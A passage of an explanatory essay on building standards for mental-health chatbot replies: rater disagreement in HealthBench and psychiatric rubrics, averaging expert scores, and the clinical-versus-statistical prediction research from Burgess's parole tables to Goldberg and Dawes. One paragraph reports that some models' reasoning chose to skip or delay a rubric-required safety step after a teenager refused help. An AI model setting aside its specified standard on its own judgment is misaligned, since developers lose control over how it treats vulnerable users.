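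Agreement can also change with the model. Bentley and colleagues found that clinicians were most consistent on conversations with GPT-4o, the oldest of their three chatbots, and that practice ratings were less consistent for chatbots with longer, more complex replies. Jafari and colleagues found that disagreement over the chatbot's limits was largest for GPT-5. A reliability figure for one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

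### Yes-or-no criteria in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test for health conversations in general, divides the judgment into much smaller parts. Physicians who have practised in 60 countries wrote its 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model checks whether a reply meets it.

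To check this automated grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 yes-or-no judgments from physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that OpenAI found agreement of 55 to 75 percent, both among physicians and between physicians and the grader. The grader did at least as well as the average physician in five of seven themes, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026), a study of training with rubrics. The grader can therefore replace a physician with little loss of consistency, although the physicians themselves were not very consistent.

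Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed the judgments and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Because 77 percent of the verdicts were that a reply met the criterion, chance alone would produce disagreement in about 35 percent of cases. Together, these two rates give an alpha of roughly 0.36, well below the figure for VERA-MH. Raters can still disagree on a yes-or-no question if it leaves room for judgment, as many of these criteria do.

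The physicians differed little in overall strictness. Which physician was judging accounted for 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, the criterion for 15.8 percent, and the particular case for the remaining 81.8 percent. On the psychiatric panel, by contrast, one member was consistently stricter about disclaimers. The physicians' case-by-case differences could still reflect differing outlooks that matter only in certain situations, or they could be random. Nobody can tell from these data, because no physician judged the same case twice. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who looked again at slides with ambiguous abnormal cells repeated their own verdict only 53 percent of the time.

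Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians split on 28.0 percent of cases in which the user's message was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4 percent where medicine had no settled answer and 13.2 percent where there was no uncertainty. Physicians apparently agree more easily on how to handle an open medical question than on how to answer a person they know too little about. The late-night message about not seeing the point belongs with the ambiguous cases, so raters would probably agree more if they saw the rest of the conversation. The gain might be small, since this factor explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

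OpenAI's 2026 successor, *HealthBench Professional*, tests models on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work. Three or more physicians write each rubric and settle its content over three phases. Their discussion can remove mistakes and vague wording. It can also resolve a dispute about values in favour of one side, and anyone who uses the rubric will see only the result.

### Agreement without evidence of benefit

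If a rubric's only question were whether a reply contains a crisis line number, any two raters would agree almost perfectly, and a simple text search could replace them. But their agreement would not show whether giving the number helps anyone.

Real rubrics are more carefully designed, but their designers can produce agreement between raters in much the same way. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) developed seven yes-or-no questions about replies to users with psychosis. They consulted psychologists and psychiatrists, tried the questions on practice examples and refined the definitions that produced poor agreement. Two raters then made 448 judgments each. Their agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters that, like alpha, corrects for chance.

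One of the questions asks whether the reply gives any actionable advice or suggestions. A "yes" counts against the reply because, according to Reese and colleagues, nobody has yet shown that language models can give people with psychosis safe and appropriate advice. This precaution is reasonable, but as the question is worded, even a suggestion to get some sleep would count as a fault. Raters could mark such suggestions consistently whether they harm people, help them or have no effect.

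SAFE-Teen has a similar case. Mock and colleagues examined the written reasoning that some models produce before they reply. In a small share of cases, the reasoning identified a risk but included a decision to skip or delay a step that the rubric required, almost always because the teenager had already refused help. The automated judge failed 68 percent of those replies. The engagement-minded psychiatrist might have agreed with some of those decisions. Persistence could lead a reluctant teenager to accept help or to end the conversation, and closer agreement among raters would not show which.

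A tight rubric is still useful. A developer can use it to check whether a new model follows the standard better than the old one, and outsiders can repeat the test. Readers can also see from the written criteria what the rubric's writers assumed. But when the writers remove disagreement by specifying exactly what counts, much of the standard comes from them, and agreement among raters is no evidence that the writers chose well.

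### Averaging raters who want different things

Developers often deal with disagreement among experts by averaging their scores, which works well for random error. In the data from Jafari and colleagues, averaging three psychiatrists' scores raised the pooled intraclass correlation (ICC) from 0.269 to 0.525.

Averaging scores works less well when raters have different aims. A safety-minded psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 for how they stated the chatbot's limits, and a culture-minded psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. The average is 3, which on the rubric means a partial disclaimer with mildly over-directive advice, a description neither psychiatrist had given those replies.

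Training on such averages can also favour a reply that no rater puts first. Suppose a safety-minded clinician gives a bare crisis number 5 points and a direct question 1 point, while an engagement-minded clinician does the reverse. Both replies average 3. If the two clinicians give 4 and 3 points to a crisis number with a stock line of sympathy, that reply has the highest average, 3.5, although it is neither clinician's first choice. If a second engagement-minded clinician joins and gives the same scores as the first, the direct question has the highest average, at 3.7 against 3.3 for the crisis number with sympathy. The choice of panel can therefore determine the standard.

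A compromise is sometimes the right answer, and both clinicians might accept the reply with the stock line. Jafari and colleagues object mainly to treating the average as a neutral measurement. They call it a policy choice because it determines which errors a chatbot makes and who bears the risk. They recommend that developers report how far raters agreed, keep the individual ratings, analyse different outlooks separately and disclose whose outlook shaped the model. Jafari told Stanford HAI that averaging the views of even 1,000 experts would not produce the truth if they disagreed. That is right where the experts want different things, but too sweeping where their disagreement is random, because a larger panel reduces random error.

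A developer could begin to distinguish inconsistent scoring from disagreement between experts by having the same experts rate the same replies again some weeks later. If an expert's scores change from one session to the next, averaging will help. Experts who repeat their own scores but still differ from one another may have different aims, or different beliefs about what helps users. Averaging their scores cannot show which aim is better or which belief is true.

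## Formulas against expert judgment: the evidence from prediction

When two experts disagree about how a reply will affect a user, later events can show who was right. Researchers have tested professionals' predictions against outcomes since the 1920s, mostly predictions about prisoners, patients, students and job applicants. They compare a professional's predictions with a formula's to see which came closer to what happened. The formula has usually done at least as well, often with less information.

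### Two ways to combine the same facts

The psychologist Paul Meehl defined the comparison between clinical judgment and mechanical prediction in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Clinical judgment, in Meehl's sense, is any informal process a professional uses to reach a conclusion from the facts. It need not involve medicine. For example, a parole board uses clinical judgment when it discusses a prisoner's file and concludes that the prisoner probably won't reoffend. Mechanical prediction follows a fixed procedure that a clerk or a computer could carry out, so the same facts always produce the same answer.

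An actuarial rule is a mechanical rule that uses how often an outcome occurred in past cases. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives tax credit eligibility as an example of a rule that is mechanical but not actuarial. Anyone whose income and expenses meet the limits qualifies, regardless of what happened to earlier applicants.

Meehl asked whether clinical or mechanical methods predict more accurately when both use the same facts and only a few outcomes are possible. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes this from the question of whether test scores are better evidence than interviews. A psychologist who forms an impression from a set of test scores is combining measurements clinically, while a clerk who adds up points for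 things an interviewer noticed is combining human observations mechanically. Neumann (2021) describes a rule that adds a test score, a grade and an interviewer's rating with equal weight. A good interviewer improves that rule's predictions but doesn't decide how much the interview counts.

In a 1941 study by Wittman, even the formula's inputs were mostly clinical impressions. Psychiatric staff rated patients with schizophrenia on 30 points, including whether they had an "anal" or "oral" character in Freud's sense, and a scale combined the ratings to predict each patient's response to electroshock therapy. The staff also made their own predictions at a conference. By the figures Grove and Meehl reprint, the scale was right for about 81 percent of 343 patients and the staff for about 45 percent. The staff apparently noticed things that mattered but combined them badly.

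### Burgess and the Illinois parolees

In 1926, prisoners escaping from an Illinois prison murdered a deputy warden, and police found letters in his office showing that officials had been selling paroles. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, describe how the governor then appointed a commission to evaluate the parole system. One of its members, the sociologist Ernest Burgess, studied whether anyone could predict which prisoners would break parole.

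Burgess sorted the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons, by 21 factors such as type of offence, age, criminal record and work record. A man's score was the number of factors on which he belonged to a category that had broken parole less often than average. Regular work before arrest earned a point, for example, because men with regular work had done better on parole. Burgess then grouped men with similar scores and worked out what share of each group had broken parole.

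*Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints the resulting table for 1,000 of the men. Of the 68 men with 16 or more points, only one broke parole, and that violation was minor. Of the 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 broke parole. Overall, 285 of the 1,000 did.

Prison psychiatrists had also classified the men as likely to break parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. Recht compares two of them with a rule that predicts success for everyone with at least ten points and failure for everyone else:

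| Predictor | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| One psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| The other psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Ten-point rule | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrist who was right about 30 percent of the predicted failures did little better than chance, since 28.5 percent of all the men failed. Grove and Meehl give a slightly different account, in which three psychiatrists were a little better than the formula at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. In both accounts, the psychiatrists had an advantage because they could leave hard cases undecided, while the formula had to classify everyone.

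The formula also had an advantage. On Schuessler's account, Burgess chose which categories earned points by looking at the outcomes of the same men he then tested the scores on. Grove and Meehl write that expert opinion decided which factors were favourable, which would remove this advantage. But Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, also describes checking the factors against past cases before adding them up. The study was therefore not a clean test on new people, though the formula probably gained little from this because there were so many cases and the weights were not fine-tuned.

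Burgess hoped a formula would make parole fairer as well as more accurate, but its factors included race or nationality and "social types" such as hobo and ne'er-do-well. A fixed rule applies such categories consistently, whether or not they are fair.

### What the reviews found

Grove and Meehl report that the statistical method equalled or beat clinical judgment in all of the about 20 comparisons published by 1954. Meehl had originally counted one as a win for the clinicians, but a later correction to that study's statistics made it a tie.

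Grove, Zald and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis in 2000, four years after Grove and Meehl summarised it. It covers 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on subjects including medical diagnosis, parole violation and business failure. The researchers counted a study as a win only if one method led by at least 0.1 on a common scale, which is equivalent to being right 60 percent of the time rather than 50 percent, or to a correlation with the outcome of 0.57 rather than 0.50. By this standard, the formula was ahead in 64 studies, the clinicians were ahead in 8, and 64 were ties. Recht puts the threshold at about five percentage points, but Grove and Meehl's examples show that the two methods could differ by nearly ten points and still tie.

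The eight studies in which clinicians predicted more accurately than the formula had no obvious feature in common. They were not concentrated in one profession or one kind of prediction, so they don't point to a field in which clinicians are reliably better. Training and experience also made little difference to how clinicians compared with the formula.

In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than they did, which counts against the objection that the comparisons were unfair to the clinicians. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, counsellors predicted students' college grades from test results, school records, personality scores, an eight-page form and an interview. The formula used only one aptitude score and the student's high school record. It predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades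 better.

The clinicians' extra information makes the formula's wins more impressive, but it also makes the clinicians' eight wins harder to interpret. Grove and Meehl attribute those eight to chance and to the extra information, which may be right but is an explanation after the fact. A clinician who wins because an interview revealed something useful has still made a better prediction, even if a formula might have used the interview better.

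Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found 67 studies, spanning 56 years, of predictions by mental health clinicians. In the 48 comparisons from the most rigorous studies, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate than the clinicians. Recht reports that 52 percent of these comparisons favoured statistics, 38 percent showed similar accuracy and 10 percent favoured the clinicians, a slightly better result for clinicians than in the broader review.

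The gap can be large in hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas had predicted how employees or students would perform. These were the average correlations between predictions and results:

| Result | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
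| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's predictions had a correlation with job performance more than 50 percent higher than the experts' predictions did. The formula accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in performance and the experts for about 8 percent. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a moderately selective employer that combines the information by judgment can lose a quarter of the improvement in hiring that its selection system could bring.

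These averages need some caution. A formula fitted to one group of people tends to do worse on the next, because some of the patterns it fits occurred in the first group by chance. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this, and under their strictest correction the formula no longer did better than the experts on two of the five results, though it did no worse. They also acknowledge that some studies may have gone unpublished, which they expect would bias the published record towards formulas. The narrow result for other academic outcomes includes expert predictions for only 161 students.

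The three reviews include some of the same studies, so they do not independently confirm one another. Unpublished results could have made the formula's lead look larger than it is. They are less likely to explain why clear wins for clinicians are so rare, since a study in which experienced professionals beat a formula would have been notable and welcome to the profession, and so likely to be published.

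The more recent suicide research is less one-sided. In Boston, the questionnaire clearly predicted better than the clinicians, but machine learning's lead in the review by Corke and colleagues could have been due to chance.

### Why one forecast for everyone can win

Recht argues that the formula's success follows almost automatically from how researchers score predictions. Recht's derivation uses an argument that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945.

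Suppose that a parole board has to give each prisoner a probability of reoffending, using only a written record. Under Meehl's rules, two prisoners with identical records must receive the same forecast, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. Let p be the forecast for everyone with a certain record and q the share of them who go on to reoffend. Let S(p, 1) be the score for forecasting p when a prisoner reoffends, and S(p, 0) the score when a prisoner does not. The average score for people with that record is then:

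average score = q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

Once the board has chosen a way of scoring forecasts, the best forecast for a prisoner depends only on q. The prisoner's name, manner and history make no difference unless they are in the record. The average score for the whole prison population is the average of the scores for each record, weighted by how many prisoners have that record, so the board does best overall by making the best forecast for each record.

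A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for reoffending and 0 for not reoffending. Lower scores are better. Take 100 parolees with the same record, 30 of whom reoffend. If the board forecasts 0.3 for all of them, its average score is:

0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

Now suppose a clinician thinks the parolees differ and gives half of them a forecast of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, but in effect assigns the forecasts at random. The average forecast is still 0.3, which matches the overall rate. But a forecast of 0.1 scores 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, and a forecast of 0.5 also scores 0.25, so the clinician does worse than the board.

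The cost of the scattered forecasts is easier to see if the Brier score is rewritten as:

average Brier score = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q × (1 − q), here 0.21, is the uncertainty that remains for anyone who has only the record. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for a forecast that differs from the true rate. Both of the clinician's forecasts differ from the true rate by 0.2, which adds 0.04.

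Real professionals forecast inconsistently, though not at random. Kuncel and colleagues describe research in which judges gave the same kind of fact more weight for one candidate than for another. As a result, even a formula that copied a judge's usual weights tended to predict more accurately than the judge. Some of the variation in professionals' forecasts therefore has the same effect as the random scatter in the example.

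Recht's conclusion that statistical rules win "almost by definition" is still too strong for actual formulas. The derivation gives the best possible forecast when the rate q is known, but the board has to estimate q before release from past prisoners, few of whom may have the same record. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow 2,097,152 combinations, so he could not have calculated a rate for each one. He grouped men by their totals, and so treated men with different records alike.

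A formula can still work well when the estimated rate is somewhat wrong. If the board thought the rate was 0.4, its forecasts would score 0.22, which is still better than the clinician's score. But a badly built formula can do worse than a good clinician, and a clinician could also forecast 0.3 for everyone.

### The broken leg

In Meehl's best-known example, a formula seems clearly wrong. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. The table has no entry for broken legs, so it still gives a 90 percent chance, while anyone who knows about the injury would put the chance near zero.

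The example does not satisfy the assumption that two people with the same record must get the same forecast. Suppose the clinician's forecasts for the 100 parolees reflect something real that the record leaves out. Of the 50 who receive a forecast of 0.5, 25 reoffend, and of the 50 who receive 0.1, 5 do. The clinician's average score is now 0.17, which is better than the board's 0.21.

With forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5, the clinician has to place 20 of the 30 reoffenders in the higher group just to match the board's score, while chance alone would put about 15 there. A clinician who placed 18 in the higher group would have noticed something that was not in the record, but would still score worse than the board, at about 0.226, because the forecasts were more confident than that insight justified. Professionals can therefore be right that they notice things a formula cannot include and still predict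 less accurately than the formula does.

Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes spot exceptions, and proposed counting how often the exceptions they claim are right. A parole board has reason to allow an officer's exceptions if they prove more accurate than the table's predictions, but should ignore them if they prove less accurate, however sure the officer feels. In Meehl's words, "always the actuary will have the final word." The board could also add a recurring exception to the formula, just as someone could add a line about broken legs to Glotz's table.

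The evidence suggests that useful exceptions are rare, or that professionals see too many of them. Kuncel and colleagues cite research showing that judges' insights add little or no accuracy beyond a formula using the same facts. Schuessler describes a test of more intimate knowledge, in which prisoners in 1934 gave their hunches about how 150 fellow inmates would do on parole. When researchers later checked 110 of the cases, the hunches were slightly less accurate than the Burgess method, and neither was much more accurate than predicting the same result for everyone.

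### When the formula can fail

Recht's argument applies only when there is a short list of possible outcomes. A parole board can count how many people reoffended, but nobody can calculate a success rate for answers to open-ended questions, because they have no fixed set of results. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for such questions.

The facts must also be in a form that a machine can process. A formula can use human observations, such as a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn, but only if someone records them. Machines can process more kinds of information now than they could in 1954. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed health records.

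A formula also predicts well only if the future resembles the past. Illinois began using Burgess's method in 1933 and issued a larger table in 1938, based on men paroled between 1925 and 1935. Schuessler reports that a researcher checked this table against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. They broke parole less often than it predicted, by about 13 percent on average. Lloyd Ohlin found the same problem in a study of 8,013 parolees from 1936 to 1944, and devised a way to update the table every year from the men who had just finished their first year on parole. But according to Stevenson and Cox, the prison at Pontiac used an unchanged version of the formula into the 1950s.

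Kuncel and colleagues respond to a similar worry about hiring by arguing that formulas still work well when conditions change. The qualities that make a good manager have stayed much the same for decades, and moderate changes in the weights hardly affect how well a formula predicts. The parole results may be consistent with this. Violation rates fell throughout the Illinois table, so it could have overstated everyone's risk while still ranking the men roughly correctly. A correlation would not show that overstatement, because it measures only how closely predictions and results rise and fall together. A board that wanted to release the safest 100 men might have lost little by using the old table, but one that released only men with a predicted risk below 20 percent would have kept many in prison because of outdated risk estimates.

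Sometimes a formula's ranking of cases by risk also fails. Schuessler describes a table built from 5,683 federal prisoners released in the year to June 1934, in which violation rates changed steadily with the score. Among prisoners released in the following six months, the rates varied erratically with the score. Such changes can mislead professionals too, because their experience also comes from past cases. They would have an advantage only if they noticed the change sooner than the people maintaining the formula.

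### The score decides the winner

Recht's central point, which he calls "metrical determinism", is that once people agree on how to score predictions, the scoring method determines which way of predicting is best. Burgess's table shows how much can depend on the choice of scoring method. The counts below come from the table's 1,000 men, and the last column treats releasing a man who breaks parole as twice as bad as wrongly predicting that a man will break it.

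| Rule | Violators identified | Men wrongly expected to fail | Total mistakes | Cost if a missed violator counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict success for everyone | 0 of 285 | 0 | 285 | 570 |
| Predict failure below 7 points | 76 of 285 | 34 | 243 | 452 |
| Predict failure below 10 points | 202 of 285 | 195 | 278 | 361 |

If every mistake counts the same, the seven-point rule is best, and the ten-point rule that matched the psychiatrists is barely better than predicting success for everyone. If a missed violator counts double, the ten-point rule is best. The choice between the rules therefore depends on how much each kind of mistake matters, which can't be determined from the table.

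The small improvement in total mistakes is typical of early parole research. Schuessler reports that 22 published tables reduced errors by an average of only 16 percent compared with predicting the most common result for everyone. The reduction was small because too few prisoners had a risk close to zero or one. A formula can therefore predict better than experts and still leave most of the uncertainty.

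In medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that differences between formulas and doctors probably came from how much evidence each required before diagnosing a disease. A method that requires less evidence misses fewer sick patients but wrongly diagnoses more healthy ones. Which method is better for a given condition depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so counting correct diagnoses can favour the worse method.

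Some critics reject averages when the decision concerns one person. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 percent chance of doing so. In his view, that person either will or will not reoffend, and the causes lie in the person's own life. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered this kind of argument by saying that if every patient were unique, doctors could not learn from earlier patients. Grove and Meehl imagine a doctor who recommends an operation but, when asked how often it works, says that the patient is unique and that percentages make no difference. They think no patient should be satisfied with that. The success rate is still the best guide to whether to have the operation, even though it does not show what will happen to that patient.

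This reply is good when the patient and the statistician care about the same result. Recht is still concerned about decisions where they don't. A judge or a family doctor may consider benefits to a person that the score omits, and a formula chosen for its average score will leave those benefits out. If the judge then scores worse than the formula, the comparison does not show whether the judge predicted badly or had a different goal.

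## Whether the prediction evidence applies to writing standards

The research on formulas and professionals is about forecasts, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. A behavioural standard says what to do. The argument from one to the other can be put in three steps:

1. Formulas fitted to outcomes predict at least as well as experts.
2. Choosing how an AI should act is a matter of predicting which act leads to the best result.
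3. So standards should be fitted to outcomes.

The reviews support the claim about formulas when there are few possible outcomes, the facts are on record and there are enough past cases. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reported that a formula needs at least 15 or 20 cases per predictor before fitted weights predict better than equal weights for new people. A rubric with 30 items would therefore need at least 450 to 600 conversations with known outcomes, and probably far more if the outcome is rare. Large developers have enough conversations, but they would also need to know what happened to the users.

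The claim that choosing an action is a matter of prediction is weaker, because it leaves out cause and effect and doesn't define "best".

### Forecasting a crisis and preventing one

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two people who care about rain. One sees clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The other faces a drought and has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance. A weather forecast is enough to decide about the umbrella, because an umbrella doesn't change the weather and everyone knows what it does. It is no help with the rain dance, which is worth paying for only if dancing causes rain. In words, their formula for the value of acting is:

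change in payoff = direct benefit of acting, given the outcome + (value of the outcome × effect of acting on the outcome)

An umbrella has only the direct benefit, and a rain dance has only the effect on the outcome.

Their main example, hip and knee replacement among older Americans, is an umbrella problem. Recovery takes months, so patients who die within a year gain little from the operation. The researchers fitted a formula to the insurance records of 65,395 patients and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4 percent of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but about half of the 1 percent with the highest predicted risk did. The researchers excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. They could use the formula to identify operations that were likely to be futile because doctors already knew what the surgery did for patients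 who lived.

Parole is similar. Burgess's table predicted only what would happen if a man was released, but the board already knew that a man kept in prison could not break parole. A developer choosing between reply A, the crisis number, and reply B, the direct question, doesn't know the result of either. This choice is closer to the rain dance, because a reply's value depends mostly on its effect on the user.

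Suppose these were the true risks for two kinds of user (the figures are invented):

| User | Crisis within 30 days after reply A | Crisis within 30 days after reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Has attempted suicide before | 30% | 30% |
| Has no such history but has just lost a job | 8% | 4% |

A good forecasting formula would correctly rank the user with a past attempt as far more likely to have a crisis than the user who has lost a job. But the choice of reply makes no difference to the first user's risk, while it halves the second's. If the chatbot had always given reply A, its records would show only the 30 percent and the 8 percent. The developer could use them to predict crises accurately but could not tell which reply to make the standard.

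Medical statisticians have made the same point about treatment. According to *Risk-based decision making* (2023), a doctor needs to know the risk of an outcome under each option, given the patient's characteristics, which differs from what standard prediction models provide. *From algorithms to action* (2022) argues that more data or a better algorithm will not close this gap, because the problem is causal. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) concludes from a mathematical model that the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best one for choosing what to do. In the table, a past attempt predicts a crisis better than the lost job does, but the lost job is more useful for deciding how to reply.

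Psychiatrists' poor record at forecasting does not prove that a forecasting formula would choose better replies. This is not an argument for relying on experts, though, because a psychiatrist who says that one reply is safer than another is also making a claim about cause and effect, usually with less data.

Some decisions about a chatbot are umbrella problems, though. If a company already knew that a banner with crisis services helps people in crisis and mildly annoys everyone else, the decision to show it would depend only on how likely the user was to be in crisis, and the evidence for formulas would apply directly.

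### What counts as the best result

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the decision maker already knows the value of each result. The people who write a standard for a chatbot also have to decide those values.

Dawes describes a dispute in which people had mixed up the two tasks. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that these bullets caused far worse injuries. Both sides found ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers wanted it to stop a person from returning fire, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these three points. The policymakers couldn't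 agree on how much each point mattered, so the researchers weighted all three equally. The city adopted the highest-scoring bullet, which stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them.

Konya and colleagues divided the work in much the same way, asking the public for objectives and experts for rules. But Denver was lucky that one bullet beat the old one on every count. Dawes adds that for eight of the bullets, any bullet that was better on stopping power or harm was worse on the other. Whatever weights Denver gave the two, the best choice would have been one of these eight, but which one depended on the weights.

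A reply that asks about suicide and also gives the crisis number might similarly satisfy people who disagree about reply A and reply B. If no reply is best in every respect, someone still has to decide how much putting users off matters compared with preventing crises, and outcome data can't determine that.

Anyone could also check the ballistics experts' ratings by firing the bullets, whereas clinicians who rate replies get no such feedback.

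A narrower version of the argument still holds. Once people have chosen a standard's aims, they should use evidence of the replies' effects to decide which reply serves those aims. Forecasts of who will have a crisis don't provide evidence of those effects.

### A rubric is already a formula

Another problem with the argument is that it contrasts formulas with experts, even though experts can write formulas. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) describes the usual rubric score as a weighted sum like the one Konya and colleagues used, except that each criterion counts as either met (1) or not met (0). The same verdicts therefore always produce the same score. This is mechanical combination in Meehl's sense, even if clinicians wrote every criterion and no one has followed up any users.

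Deciding whether a criterion is met can still involve judgment. In *Autorubric* (2026), two language models checked research reports from three AI systems against 931 criteria and disagreed on 600 of the 2,793 verdicts. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) removed nearly all of this judgment from a rubric for AI agents that use software tools. A program checks facts such as whether the agent called a required tool, and a language model decides only whether the agent refused. Training on this rubric cut one model's average risk score on four safety tests from 52.7 to 15.9 percent, while training on a cruder rule cut it to 24.2 percent. Although the rubric was almost entirely mechanical, another language model had written its criteria from templates, and nobody had fitted it to outcomes in the world.

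The source of the criteria is therefore a separate choice from the method of scoring a reply. Counselling research combines the two in several ways. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), a language model reads the transcript of a therapy session and marks each item of an established rating scale 0 or 1. Two other studies used conversations from Crisis Text Line, a free counselling service by text message. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) trained a forecaster on whole conversations, counting those that the person in crisis abandoned as failures and those that the person later called helpful as successes. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (2016) fitted a regression, a formula that gives each feature a weight, mainly to the words counsellors used. The regression identified good and bad outcomes correctly about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

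| | One overall verdict | Separate items combined by a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria from experts | Doctors placing a chatbot's reply on a ten-point slider from safe to harmful | HealthBench's physician-written criteria; the item-by-item marking in *Scaling Therapy Supervision* |
| Criteria from outcomes | Neonatal nurses whose intuition developed through seeing blood tests; the forecaster in *Hanging in the Balance* | Burgess's parole points; the regression in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* |

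The forecaster always gives the same answer to the same text, so Meehl would have called it mechanical, but it has no list of criteria that anyone could read.

Unlike the professionals, most formulas in the research on prediction combined items by a rule and took their weights from outcomes. When such a formula predicts better than the professionals, the rule alone may explain much of the improvement. The result would then support using rubrics, but not necessarily fitting them to outcomes. Goldberg and Dawes separated the effect of the rule from that of outcome-based weights by testing rules whose weights did not come from outcomes.

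### Replacing judges with models of themselves

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) begins with a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges from telephone interviews how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist seldom learns what happened, so there are no outcomes to fit a formula to. Goldberg proposed fitting a formula to the psychologist's own judgments and using it in the psychologist's place. People get tired, bored and distracted, and give different answers to the same facts on different days. The formula keeps the psychologist's general way of judging and removes these fluctuations.

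Goldberg tested whether models of psychologists' judgments could be more accurate than the psychologists themselves. He used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had judged how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based only on the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a model by calculating the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the models' ratings. Of the 29 models, 25 did better than the psychologist whose ratings they were based on. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72 percent still did better.

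Goldberg's equations explain the result:

accuracy of the model = G × R

accuracy of the judge = (G × R × consistency) + extra insight

Here G is how closely the judge's usual weighting matches the best possible weighting, and R is how well the best weighting predicts the diagnosis. Consistency is how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's own weighting. Extra insight is anything valid that a weighted sum misses, such as an informative combination of scores. On average, G was 0.68 and R was 0.46, which gives the model an accuracy of 0.31. Multiplying this by the psychologists' consistency of 0.77 reduces it to 0.24, and extra insight adds back about 0.05. The psychologists therefore lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained through insight.

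Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues also modelled legal judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, and concluded that a key problem was that the judges treated noise as signal.

The improvement in Goldberg's study was small, and averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists worked better, at 0.35. Modelling that average gave 0.33, so modelling no longer helped once averaging had removed most of the inconsistency. A developer that could have a large panel rate every reply might do better to average the panel's ratings, but no panel could rate millions of replies.

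Later research mostly agrees with Goldberg. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies and found that models of judges generally did better than the judges themselves. The advantage was larger when the result was objective, and there was no clear sign that it depended on the judges' expertise. Among the exceptions, clinicians who estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests beat their own models by 0.14 to 0.17 in correlation.

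### Equal weights

Dawes asked whether the judges' weights had contributed anything to the models' success. With a colleague, he generated 10,000 formulas for each of several prediction tasks, choosing the weights at random but making sure that each predictor counted in the right direction. They also tried giving every predictor the same weight, after putting all the predictors on a common scale. These are the average correlations with the actual results:

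| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
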